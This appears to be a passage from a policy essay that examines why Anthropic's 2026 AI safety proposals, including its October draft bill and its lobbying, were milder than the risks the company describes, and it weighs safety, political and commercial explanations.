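The Fudan scholars proposed a narrower political motive, that Anthropic wanted to repair its relations with the Trump administration. They pointed out that Amodei supported tighter controls on chip exports and would ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States. But a company mainly seeking the president's favor would have left out Amodei's calls to make all autonomous weapons accountable to courts and legislatures and to stop the government from buying Americans' personal data for mass surveillance.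 It would also have left out Anthropic's terms for preemption, since Trump was urging Congress to override state AI rules, as The American Bazaar (2026) reported the next day.

If the aim was to win the government's favor, the plan failed quickly, as the government restricted Anthropic's newest models on 12 June. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that the two sides would soon make up and then have the same fight six weeks later. Trump and Amodei had a private dinner in September, according to Lansing, but that month Trump also mocked Amodei online as a "perfect little angel".

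The political explanation fits less well with two occasions when Anthropic asked for less than influential lawmakers wanted. In July 2024 California's legislature was moving toward a stricter bill, SB 1047, and Anthropic asked to weaken it. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that was weaker on evaluators than the FRONTIER Act, while senators from both parties were already discussing a power to block models. Anthropic could answer that a bill needs support from more than its sponsors. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even after the amendments, and Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, expected resistance in Congress too. But the draft's preemption of state laws was also a political disadvantage, because it divided Democrats in Congress, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

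### Asking for less than the danger implies

Safety advocates accept most of what Anthropic says about the danger and ask why its proposals are so mild. In September 2026 one of its researchers resigned and warned that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". A colleague put the chance that AI causes human extinction above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*

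That figure is one employee's opinion, but even a much lower one would be extraordinarily high by the standards of aviation, the industry Amodei chose as his model. Aircraft designers generally have to show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion per hour of flight. Under the June framework, a developer could release its most capable model before any outside evaluator had examined it.

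The gap is widest for automated research. Mowshowitz interprets the share-sale filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. In the June framework, Anthropic treated such research as a catastrophic risk but proposed no limit on it.

Amodei replies that rules should become stricter as the danger grows. He wrote that AI might "perhaps relatively soon" be more like nuclear material than like airplanes, which could call for more aggressive measures, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". Anthropic has also said why it will not slow down alone. Bloomberg reported that the company suggested in a June blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Mowshowitz found the same position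 in the October filing, where Anthropic accepted evaluators inside the company but wanted the rest of its plan for pacing AI development to apply to the whole industry.

The argument that Anthropic should not slow down alone is a reasonable defense of its own conduct but a poor one of mild legislation, because a law would bind all its American competitors at once. The law would not bind foreign developers, but Amodei's answer to that problem in 2023 was export controls, and he still supported tighter ones in June 2026.

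In November he moved much closer to his critics' position by proposing that federal law limit how fast AI can improve itself. He did so after further progress in AI, an angry response to Anthropic's draft bill, and an election that gave Democrats control of Congress. His own explanation, the political explanation, and pressure from safety advocates would each account for the timing.

### The October draft and the money spent on lobbying

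Anthropic's draft bill is the hardest evidence for the company to explain. It allowed the government to block a model only if the risk was imminent and a federal court agreed. Nothing between June and October suggested that AI had become less dangerous, so a company guided only by the evidence would not have asked for weaker rules. Bot Mutiny adds that the draft let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim wrote that the bill "reads like Anthropic's business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns".

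The narrow blocking power may have an innocent explanation. In June the government had shut down two of Anthropic's models on what the company considered thin evidence, and that experience could lead anyone to want a judge involved and a high standard of proof. But the same limits protect Anthropic's revenue, so the text of the draft cannot show which reason mattered more.

Anthropic's retreat from government standards for evaluators is more revealing. Setting such standards is different from shutting down a model, and the June order gave no reason to fear them. The retreat is hard to explain except as a benefit to developers, a concession to lawmakers or poor drafting. Cimino's promise to revise the draft makes poor drafting or a misjudged concession more plausible, but he made it only after the draft leaked.

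Lobbying records do little to explain why Anthropic's position changed. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Spending by major AI companies then jumped in the third quarter (Project On Government Oversight, 2026, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company, and AI developers were also lobbying on antitrust (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Anthropic's political donations were far larger than its lobbying spending, reaching $40 million by September. A company that wanted to prevent catastrophes and one that wanted to hold back its rivals would both hire lobbyists, and the totals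 do not show what those lobbyists asked for.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's commitments will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". One such test would be a bill that delayed Anthropic's best model while a competitor's was already on sale. An earlier, smaller test would be whether the revised draft lets government set standards for evaluators.
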